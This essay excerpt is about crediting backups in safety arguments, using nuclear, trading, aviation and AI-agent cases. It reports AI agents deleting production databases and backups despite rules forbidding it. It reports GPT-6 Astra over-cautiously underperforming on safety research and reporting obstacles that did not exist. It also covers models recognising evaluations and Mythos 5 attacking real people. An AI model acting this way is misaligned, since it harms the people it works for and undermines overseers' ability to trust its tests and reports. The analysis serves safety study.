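The longest American argument about crediting operators was about fire. In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a cable seal with a candle they were using to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables, including cables for safety equipment that was supposed to be redundant. The operators shut the reactors down safely with manual controls and temporary wiring.

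One could conclude from this that operators make a good backup. The investigators concluded instead that plants needed better physical separation. Under the rule that followed in 1980, if cables for redundant shutdown equipment share a fire area, the plant has to protect one set in one of three ways:

- a barrier that withstands fire for three hours
- a barrier that withstands fire for one hour, with fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers
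- a gap of more than 20 feet (about 6 metres) with nothing combustible in it, also with detectors and automatic suppression

Many plants built their fire barriers from Thermo-Lag, which turned out in the early 1990s not to withstand fire for the required time. Instead of replacing it, some plants planned to let the cables burn and send operators to work valves and circuit breakers by hand, without asking the NRC for an exemption. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that this broke the rule. The industry replied that the practice was widespread and that it had understood NRC guidance to allow it.

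The NRC expected many exemption requests if it dealt with each plant separately, so its *Fire Protection Program* (2005) proposed making operator actions a fourth option. A plant using this option would need fire detectors and automatic suppression in the area, and would have to show that the actions were feasible and reliable. The NRC's draft guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2004), explained how to show this, including the factor-of-two time margin.

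The NRC argued that the new option offered protection comparable to the one-hour barrier or the 20-foot gap, because all three also relied on sprinklers. It also pointed to exemptions it had already granted after reviewing particular actions. But it acknowledged that replacing a passive barrier with human action could increase risk, and that the increase could be significant if the actions weren't feasible.

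The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, called the proposal a "Trojan Horse" that would undermine defence in depth. NIRS's *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005) objected that a barrier keeps the cables working, whereas an operator steps in only after their loss has been accepted. Laboratories can test a barrier in a furnace against a standard, but no equivalent test existed for a broad range of human actions. NIRS also complained that the NRC was rewarding plants for breaking the rule, and reported that one plant, Shearon Harris, had adopted more than 100 unapproved actions.

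NIRS was right that fire barriers and operator actions aren't equivalent. If a barrier holds, the control room keeps its equipment and nobody needs to diagnose anything. An operator has to complete several steps, and a large fire can interfere with more than one of them at once. But plants had credited Thermo-Lag, a passive barrier, for years before learning that it didn't work, which weakens the case for preferring barriers in principle. A simple action with hours to spare could well be safer than a defective barrier. The proposal's weakness was that it would have let plants decide for themselves that their operator actions met the criteria, with the NRC checking later through inspections.

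The industry objected to the proposal for other reasons, saying that installing automatic suppression would be expensive without clearly improving safety, that the factor of two was arbitrary, and that the calculations of time available were already conservative. The last point has some merit, since assuming that the fire immediately destroys everything in a room builds in a margin. However, a pessimistic estimate of the time available doesn't show how much longer a real crew would take than a crew in a drill.

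The NRC withdrew the proposal in March 2006. In *Fire Protection Program* (2006), it explained that plants without automatic suppression would still have needed exemptions, so the proposed rule wouldn't have reduced paperwork as intended. NIRS and the Union of Concerned Scientists supported the withdrawal, but the NRC didn't adopt the argument about defence in depth. The existing rule therefore still offers three options, as the NRC (2006) reminded plants. A plant that wants to rely on operators instead generally needs an exemption, though it can also adopt a separate, risk-based set of fire rules.

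The criteria survived as NUREG-1852, which NRC staff can use when they review such requests. Besides enough time, the NRC looks for the following:

- Operators can reach the equipment and work there despite heat, smoke, radiation and poor lighting.
- The fire won't damage the equipment they need, or the instruments that tell them to act.
- They have working radios, tools and protective gear, and know where to find them.
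- Written procedures cover the actions, and every operator who might perform them has training.
- Enough people are on shift without counting the fire brigade, since nobody can fight the fire and operate valves at the same time.
- At least one established crew has demonstrated the actions, with repeat demonstrations for complex ones.

The effort needed to justify an action depends on the margin. A short justification may be enough for a simple action if several hours are available and the fire can't impede it. If a complicated action has only tens of minutes available, the NRC warns that a plant may be unable to use this method to show that the action is reliable. Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee an exemption, because the NRC also considers whether the area still has adequate fire detection and suppression.

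### Portable pumps after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of AC power and of their normal source of cooling water. The industry responded with a programme called FLEX. Each plant first relies on installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Staff then bring out portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and two national depots can send more equipment.

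FLEX equipment was originally added to existing protection. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published guidance on also crediting it in risk-informed decisions. A plant might include a portable generator in its risk assessment and use the lower risk estimate to support keeping an installed generator out of service for longer. The portable generator would then partly substitute for existing protection instead of only adding to it.

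In 2017, NRC staff accepted that portable equipment could reduce risk, but had doubts about the estimates of equipment failure and human error. There was little data on how often portable pumps and generators fail, and failure rates for permanently installed machines might not apply to ones that people have to move and connect. Existing methods for estimating human error weren't designed for some of the tasks, such as hauling equipment into place and laying hoses. The staff updated its assessment in 2022, after the industry had collected failure data and developed new methods for analysing the human tasks.

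The credit for a portable pump depends on both the pump's reliability and the chance that the crew connects it in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump fails on one demand in ten and the crew connects it too late 8% of the time. The response then fails about 17% of the time. A spare pump that fails independently reduces this to about 9%, but even a perfect pump couldn't bring it below 8%, because the crew would still sometimes connect it too late. To do better, the plant has to shorten the task, for example with permanent hose connections, or lengthen the time available, for example with larger batteries.

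Deciding to deploy portable equipment can also take up much of the time. Operators who have lost power may hope to restart the installed generators within minutes, and sending people to fetch portable ones takes them away from that work. A drill that begins with the order to deploy does not include this delay.

Britain's 2026 draft principles take a similar approach to backups that staff bring into service later. Under principle EDS.16, ONR expects a plant's owner to analyse the loss of essential services such as electricity and cooling water, including loss of both the normal supply and its backup. Where appropriate, the owner should justify how any further backup will come into service and show that there is time to restore the supply before the consequences become unacceptable, so owning a portable generator would not be enough.

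## What happens when the failure is faster than the backup?

An analyst can credit a 20-minute human response if an hour is available. When a failure does its damage in seconds, the analyst can't credit any human response, and even an automatic trip may be too slow. Some passive safeguards are still fast enough, such as those that rely on the physics of a reactor core.

### Delayed neutrons and physical feedback

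When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Most come out almost instantly. In ordinary uranium fuel, decaying fragments of the split nuclei release about 0.65% of the neutrons, after roughly 13 seconds on average. These delayed neutrons give operators and control systems time to act.

A standard textbook calculation shows how much difference they make. Suppose each generation of neutrons takes a ten-thousandth of a second and is 0.1% larger than the one before. If every neutron came out instantly, the power would grow in one second by a factor of

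1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

With the delayed neutrons, the power makes a small jump and then takes about a minute to rise by a factor of 2.7.

This extra time disappears if something adds enough reactivity for the instant neutrons to sustain the growth by themselves. That threshold is one "dollar", the unit of reactivity in the EBR-II calculations. Above it, power can multiply many times over in a fraction of a second, while the control rods in a pressurised water reactor take about two seconds to drop.

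Only physical feedback is fast enough to help. Uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons when it is hot, so ordinary fuel weakens the chain reaction as soon as it heats up, without a sensor or a signal. Operators of TRIGA research reactors rely on a similar effect when they deliberately shoot a control rod out of the core with compressed air. This takes the reactor past the threshold, and the heating of the fuel ends the surge almost at once.

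But feedback can also work in the wrong direction, as it did at Chernobyl.

### Chernobyl's shutdown system

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were running a test meant to show that a turbine could power some of the cooling pumps as it slowed down after a power failure. The turbine was supposed to cover the roughly one minute that the plant's emergency diesel generators needed to take over the pumps.

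The reactor was running at about 6% of full power, with nearly all its control rods withdrawn. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons and the cooling water acts mainly as an absorber. When the water boils, it absorbs fewer neutrons and the chain reaction speeds up. At low power this effect was stronger than the stabilising effect of the hot fuel.

An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m. Motors started to lower the rods at about 0.4 metres a second, so the rods needed about 18 seconds to reach the bottom of the core. Each rod also had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully withdrawn. The water absorbed neutrons, so when the descending graphite pushed it out of the lower core, the shutdown system began by adding reactivity there.

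The power surged within a few seconds. Fuel broke apart, the rods jammed partway, and explosions destroyed the reactor before the rods could have been fully inserted. Engineers had observed the rods' initial effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but Chernobyl still had the same design.

A designer who credits a shutdown system has to know what it does in its first second as well as how long it takes to finish.

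### Knight Capital

Software can also do harm faster than people can respond, and has no natural feedback to slow it down. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight's order-routing software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

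The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, and Knight relied on its staff to stop it. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, says that orders kept going out while technology staff looked for the fault. Knight's risk-monitoring tool wasn't connected to order entry, so it couldn't stop the orders when the firm passed its limits. Staff also removed new code from seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made the problem worse.

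The staff could have started earlier. The SEC says in its press release that internal emails had pointed to an error in the router before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC criticised Knight for lacking an adequate control immediately before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An automatic check of this kind could have halted trading before anyone knew why the two didn't match.

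### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described how in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match.
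2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. To do this it needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions.
4. The agent sent one delete command. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the live database and its backups, so both disappeared together.

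The deletion took nine seconds. The project's rules, and apparently Cursor's built-in instructions too, prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked. Both depended on the same model obeying them, so they weren't two independent layers of protection.

Recovery took much longer.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the database and backups |
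| Within 10 minutes | Crane contacts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday 25 April | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental businesses can't find their bookings |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | PocketOS is running again from a three-month-old backup; Railway still can't say whether it can recover the rest |
| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

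In the meantime, Crane helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, puts the outage at more than 30 hours. Going by Crane's announcement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the missing three months of data came back about three days after the deletion.

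In a Railway blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the customer got all its data back and that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case of events such as hardware failure. He also says the delete command made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" to the customer, which suggests that some of them may have survived too. Railway made a similar statement about its two kinds of backup in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Neither account specifies which copy Railway restored, but the off-site one seems more likely, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

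PocketOS couldn't have credited this copy in advance, even though it worked. Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but the API that the agent used did not. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

### Recovery without prevention

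A similar accident had happened two months earlier at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform whose owner describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026). Grigorev was using an AI agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a "state file". He had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started building duplicates.

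Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process. He asked the agent to delete the duplicates and gave it the old files to compare. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and then used Terraform to destroy everything on the list. Grigorev had caught the first mistake because the output looked strange, but when the agent proposed this more dangerous command, its explanation seemed logical and he let it continue.

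At about 11 p.m. on 26 February, the command deleted two and a half years of coursework and all the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. He paid for faster support from his cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and within two hours of the deletion AWS told him it had found a copy that he could not see. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

Both companies had kept their backups where the command that deleted the original could also delete them, and both recovered because their provider held another copy. By contrast, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer who hadn't been keeping a proper copy elsewhere. He said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, including parts of the project's version history that he would have needed to restore the rest. The article relies on a Reddit post that its author later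 deleted.

A surviving copy can also take too long to use. In autumn 2026, the Swedish version of the TV competition *The Challenge* lost its finished edit, and its backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. It isn't clear that an AI agent was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that a Swedish newspaper's sources blamed one, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" after an investigation.

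| Case | What survived | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A copy that only the cloud provider could restore | Data back in about three days |
| DataTalks.Club | A copy that only the cloud provider could see | Data back in about 24 hours |
| Claude Code user | Reportedly no usable copy | Files lost |
| *The Challenge* | Raw footage | Months of editing to repeat |

A slow backup can therefore earn credit for recovery but not for prevention. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database once every two years, and restoring it from an off-site copy fails one time in 20. The off-site copy reduces permanent losses from one every two years to one every 40, but the company still has an outage every two years. If it can tolerate an outage only once in ten years, it needs another safeguard that prevents at least four out of five deletions. The same reasoning applies to the dikes around storage tanks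 in LOPA.

Even for recovery, a backup deserves credit only if the harm is reversible, the backup is out of reach of whatever caused the failure, and the recovery finishes before the delay itself does unacceptable harm. PocketOS eventually got its data back, but too late to help the rental businesses on Saturday morning. Knight couldn't simply cancel its trades. An off-site backup doesn't help when a company leaks customers' passwords, because the company can't take back the copies people have made.

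### An automated response to agents' mistakes

If people are too slow, a computer might do the recovery. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built AIR, an incident-response system that runs inside an AI agent's normal cycle of planning, acting and observing. After each step, AIR selects the rules that apply to the tool the agent just used, and the agent checks whether the step caused an incident those rules describe. If it did, the agent follows instructions to contain the damage and restore a safe state. AIR then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

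Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5. They measured how long it took to detect an incident and then to contain and repair it.

| Agent | Detection (seconds) | Response (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 6.9 | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| Simulated household robot | 8.6 | 22.2 | 30.8 |
| Agent using a web browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 37.7 |

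These times are excellent by human standards, but AIR would still not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because it starts checking after a step is complete. By then the database and backups would have been gone, and AIR could have recovered them only if the agent had access to another copy. That access might also have put the other copy at risk.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR can't reverse incidents such as deleted files, so in those cases they assess whether it can prevent a repeat. AIR's success rates are above 90% for detection, repair and preventing repeats, but the repair rate covers only the categories of incident they considered repairable. The code-writing agent caused 567 incidents in their tests, and AIR repaired all 122 in those categories, about 22% of the total. The rest included posting sensitive files online and deleting them. The household robot caused more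 repairable incidents, and AIR dealt with 134 out of 143.

AIR was also tested under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote its rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks, so the rules roughly matched what AIR had to detect. When they asked GPT-5 to write the rules instead, it sometimes proposed impossible repairs, such as "restore deleted file". AIR also relies on the agent to recognise its own mistake, and an agent that misunderstood what it was deleting may misunderstand the result too. Xiao and colleagues suggest referring uncertain cases to a person or a separate checker. This would reduce the dependence on the agent, but referring cases to a person would bring back the delay.

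A safety argument can reasonably credit AIR with limiting damage that builds up over several steps if tests cover the relevant incidents, but not with preventing an irreversible single-step action, at least the first time it happens.

### Speeding up the backup or slowing the hazard

After Chernobyl, engineers made the shutdown system in the remaining RBMK reactors faster, cutting the time for full rod insertion from 18 seconds to about 12 and adding a set of rods that could enter the core in about 2.5 seconds. They also changed the rod design to reduce the initial rise in reactivity. To slow the hazard, they used more highly enriched fuel and put extra absorbers in the core, which weakened the effect of boiling water on the chain reaction.

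Software developers have the same two options. They can speed up the backup by automating it and placing it before the harmful action, like the check that was missing at Knight. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a small, fast model alongside the agent and pausing briefly between steps so that the model can finish its check before the agent moves on. A pause after each step would help with damage that accumulates, but for a command like the one at PocketOS, the pause has to come before the command takes effect.

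The other option is to slow the hazard, as ONR asks in principle KP.6 of its draft. Ideally, a fault should move the plant towards a safer state or have no significant effect. Failing that, the plant should have "long time constants", so that quantities such as temperature and pressure change slowly.

Railway has now done something similar, announcing in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the programming interface would also be reversible for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deletion of the backups too, and summarises the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would almost certainly have saved his data.

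A delay before a deletion becomes permanent helps only if someone uses the time to notice and reverse it. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour recovery window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. The company needs either a longer window or an alert that reaches someone at the weekend.

The delay also has to apply to every route. Before the accident, Railway had a 48-hour delay, but only on the dashboard, where people usually work. An agent also shouldn't be able to switch the delay off. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but he notes that explicit commands can still disable it. He no longer lets agents run Terraform.

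Rate limits slow a hazard that consists of many small actions. Claude Code reportedly deleted about 470 files a second. At ten files a second, the same deletion would have taken about 80 minutes, which might have been long enough for the developer to notice. But a limit on the number of commands would not have helped PocketOS, where the agent sent only one. The limit has to apply to the amount of harm, such as the volume of data deleted or the value of shares traded.

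Slowing everything down would create new problems. Automated software pipelines depend on commands taking effect at once, and a company may urgently need to delete a leaked password. AIR's checks made harmless tasks take about 40% longer. Delaying an emergency stop would be harmful, so designers have to separate commands that create a hazard from those that end one.

Removing the dangerous ability altogether may be better. A token that could only manage web domains would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible, no matter how fast the agent worked. Crane complained that Railway didn't offer tokens limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. However, the ordinary tokens he describes differ in which parts of an account they can reach, and he doesn't describe one limited to domain changes. A token restricted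 to the test environment might have protected the live database, but only if PocketOS had kept the two environments properly separate.

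## What if the backup has already failed and nobody knows?

A backup's speed does not matter if it has already failed and nobody has noticed. When a pump that runs all day stops, somebody usually finds out quickly. But a relief valve or a spare generator sits idle for months, and a fault in it may have no visible effect until the device is needed in an accident. Engineers call this a latent failure and look for it with proof tests, in which a technician operates the idle device to see whether it still works.

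### How testing sets the failure probability

Suppose a valve that must close in an emergency develops hidden faults at a rate of λ a year. A technician tests it every τ years and repairs any fault the test reveals. The valve's average PFD follows in four steps:

1. Just after a test the valve works, so the chance that it has failed is zero.
2. After t years the chance is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small.
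3. Just before the next test, the chance has therefore risen to about λτ.
4. A demand could come at any moment, so the PFD is the average over the interval. The chance rises from zero to λτ in almost a straight line, so the average is half of λτ.

average PFD ≈ λτ / 2

If a backup develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average (λ = 0.02 per year) and is tested every year, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.01, the value Kenexis credits for a relief valve. Testing every two years instead would double that probability.

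The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, but a technician might check that the valve moves without checking that it closes tightly enough to stop the flow. Let C, the coverage, be the fraction of faults that the test can find. The rest stay in the valve until somebody replaces it after T years, so they build up over T instead of τ:

average PFD ≈ Cλτ / 2 + (1 − C)λT / 2

With C = 0.9 and T = 20, the terms are 0.009 and 0.020, so the PFD is 0.029, almost three times the figure for a perfect test. If the relief valve on the distillation column had this PFD, the column would burst about 3 times in 100,000 years and miss its target.

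| Share of faults the test finds (C) | PFD with yearly tests | PFD with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.0008 |
| 90% | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| 70% | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| 50% | 0.105 | 0.100 |

Testing twelve times as often makes a perfect test twelve times as effective, but it barely helps when the test misses half the faults. The owner would do better to add a different test that finds some of the missed faults, or to replace the valve sooner.

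You can't detect a low C from the plant's records, because they list only the faults that technicians found. Technicians find fewer faults with a poor test than with a good one, so a poor test makes the valves look more reliable.

Tests can also cause latent failures. If a technician leaves the valve disabled after one test in 100 and nobody notices until the next test, this adds about 0.01 to the PFD. More frequent testing doesn't reduce that figure, because each test is another chance to make the mistake.

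### Buncefield

Two official reports describe what went wrong at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London: the final report of the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board (2008), and *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), by the British regulators of major-hazard sites.

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. A gauge showed control room staff the level and triggered their alarms. If the gauge failed, an independent high-level switch was supposed to sound another alarm and stop the flow. Concrete retaining walls around the tank were meant to contain any spill.

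The gauge stuck at about 3:05 a.m. and went on showing the same level while the tank filled. The control-room alarms took their readings from the gauge, so none sounded. The independent switch didn't work either. Staff therefore didn't know they needed to stop the flow, though they had about two and a half hours to do so before the tank overflowed. Petrol began to pour from vents in the tank's roof at about 5:37 a.m., and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour exploded at 6:01 a.m., injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days.

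Staff knew the gauge was unreliable, as it had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. They sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called a contractor, but they didn't always log the fault, and nobody established the cause. The depot was therefore relying on the switch much more heavily than a designer would expect for a last line of defence.

The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position after each test. The installers thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. Without it, the switch could respond correctly during a test but be left inoperable afterwards. The test could not detect this fault and could even cause it.

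The retaining walls failed too. Fuel and firefighting water leaked through joints and through holes left by tie bars used in construction, and polluted the groundwater. A retaining wall is entirely passive, but it may stand dry for decades, and a visual inspection won't necessarily show whether it can hold liquid in a fire.

### One failure away from a crash

Two failures together can destroy an aircraft that would survive either one alone. Under US guidance, a catastrophic combination should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Designers could previously meet that limit by combining a common latent (undetected) failure with a very rare second failure. If a backup had already failed on one flight in ten, and the main system failed once in 100 million hours, the combined rate would be one in a billion hours, even though a tenth of flights would take off with no working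 backup if the main system failed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged that its regulations didn't rule out designs with such latent failures, and that weak standards for controlling them had contributed to accidents and incidents. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), published that August, added a rule for catastrophes that result from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

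- Building in further fault tolerance is impractical.
- Once any single latent failure has occurred, the chance that one more failure causes the catastrophe is "remote". The rule defines this in words, and the guidance puts it at no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
- For each evident failure, the latent failures that could combine with it have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

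All the designs below reach one in a billion, but only the second meets both limits.

| Chance that the backup has already failed | Main system failures per flight hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | Too likely to be flying without a backup |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Within both limits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Too dangerous once the backup has failed |

The limit of 1 in 1,000 determines how often mechanics must inspect the backup. If it develops one hidden fault per million flight hours, λτ/2 stays within the limit only if they inspect it at least every 2,000 hours. This again assumes that inspections find every fault. If they missed 10% of faults, those faults alone would give an average probability of 0.003 that the backup had failed over a service life of 60,000 hours, so the design would exceed the limit however often mechanics inspected it.

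The schedule matters only if airlines follow it. Inspections for these faults were already industry practice, but no regulation required them. Manufacturers must now put the necessary tasks in the airworthiness limitations section of the maintenance instructions. The rule applies to manufacturers seeking to certify a design, so it doesn't by itself remove latent failures from aircraft already in service. An advisory group recommended consistent criteria in 2010, and the European regulator adopted them in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA did.

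### Volkswagen's emissions software

Unlike a padlock or a corroded valve, Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

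The laboratory test had zero coverage of this fault, so repeating it every week on every car would not have revealed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 report, two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory far exceeded the limit on the road, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result made it hard to blame the equipment or the driving conditions for the Volkswagens' results.

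Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose. An AI model can come to behave differently under test without anybody intending it.

### Models that recognise an evaluation

Developers test a model's behaviour by giving it tasks in which it could do something harmful or dishonest, and counting how often it does. The model may recognise the task as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

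A model can suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so it didn't necessarily behave differently in 96% of cases. But there is evidence that awareness can change behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

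Models can also behave less safely in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether an agent respects warnings. Agents that guessed this succeeded 61% of the time, but agents that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 23%, presumably because some took the warnings for an attack.

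Hsu and Arnesen then told agents directly that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results a lot. This may also explain Fable's response, because the added line revealed what the test was about as well as that it was a test. The comparison is limited because the real cases only roughly matched the test, and six models from one company are a small sample.

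A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. False alarms waste effort, but missed faults lead to unearned credit, and nobody can tell from the score how many faults were missed.

The problem also seems to be growing. OpenAI says that models get better at detecting tests with each generation, so a setting that was realistic for one model may look artificial to the next. thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's awareness made the tests much less informative. A developer who had somehow measured C for last year's model couldn't assume the same value for this year's.

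### Research help that quietly gets worse

GPT-6 Astra also did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. OpenAI published its findings on 4 November 2026, and thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes them at length. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions, add unnecessary steps and report obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour flagged nothing in most of these sessions.

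To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, presenting one version as safety research and the other as research into making models more capable. Only names, comments and documentation differed, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

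OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what accounted for the difference.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the model's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Runs in which the model stated a decision to withhold help accounted for only 0.3 of the 5 points that remained after refusals, so searching its written reasoning for an admission would have missed most of the problem. The last row suggests that ethical doubts were involved, but it doesn't prove that they caused the drop, because tasks that raise doubts may differ in other ways.

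OpenAI found no evidence that the model was deliberately obstructing safety research. Its simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, since many of the tasks, such as training another model to avoid a monitor, sound harmful out of context. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI couldn't determine exactly why.

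A model that underperforms out of excessive caution still does incomplete work. If a developer uses it to search for flaws in another system, it may find fewer of them and still deliver a normal-looking report. The motive does help predict where this will happen. Excessive caution would mainly affect tasks that sound dangerous, whereas a model that underperforms strategically might do so wherever detection mattered most.

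People discovered the problem because they got frustrated with their work. One project on evaluating sabotage by models made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly after the researchers switched to another model. Without a second model to compare with Astra, they might have concluded that the project itself was difficult.

### Why more of the same tests don't help

Valves rust, but a model's weights don't change between training runs, so a dangerous tendency is more like a design fault that was there from the start. The time intervals in the formula then matter less than C. Say a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous tendency, and the model passes a test that never raises false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the tendency is still there:

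chance after a pass = 0.1(1 − C) / (1 − 0.1C)

All three developers see the same clean result. The chance falls to about 1% if the test would reveal the tendency nine times in ten, but only to about 5% if it would reveal it half the time. If the test would never reveal it (C = 0), the chance stays at 10%.

Repeating the test helps if chance decides whether a run reveals the fault. A model that misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks would do so at least once in 300 realistic tests about 95% of the time. But if the model recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, while misbehaving at its usual 1% rate in the other 4%, the chance of catching it in 300 tests falls to 11%. The developer would then need about 7,500 tests to get back to 95%. If the model suspects every test, no number of tests is enough. The developer doesn't know which of these cases applies, and even a very long run of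 good results is consistent with all of them.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. A developer who accepts good results from tests the model recognised but dismisses bad ones as artificial will overestimate the model's safety.

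### Varied tests

Developers can reply that they use several kinds of test, but a second test may add nothing if a model can detect both from the same clues. Two tests that each find 70% of dangerous tendencies would together find 91% only if their misses were independent.

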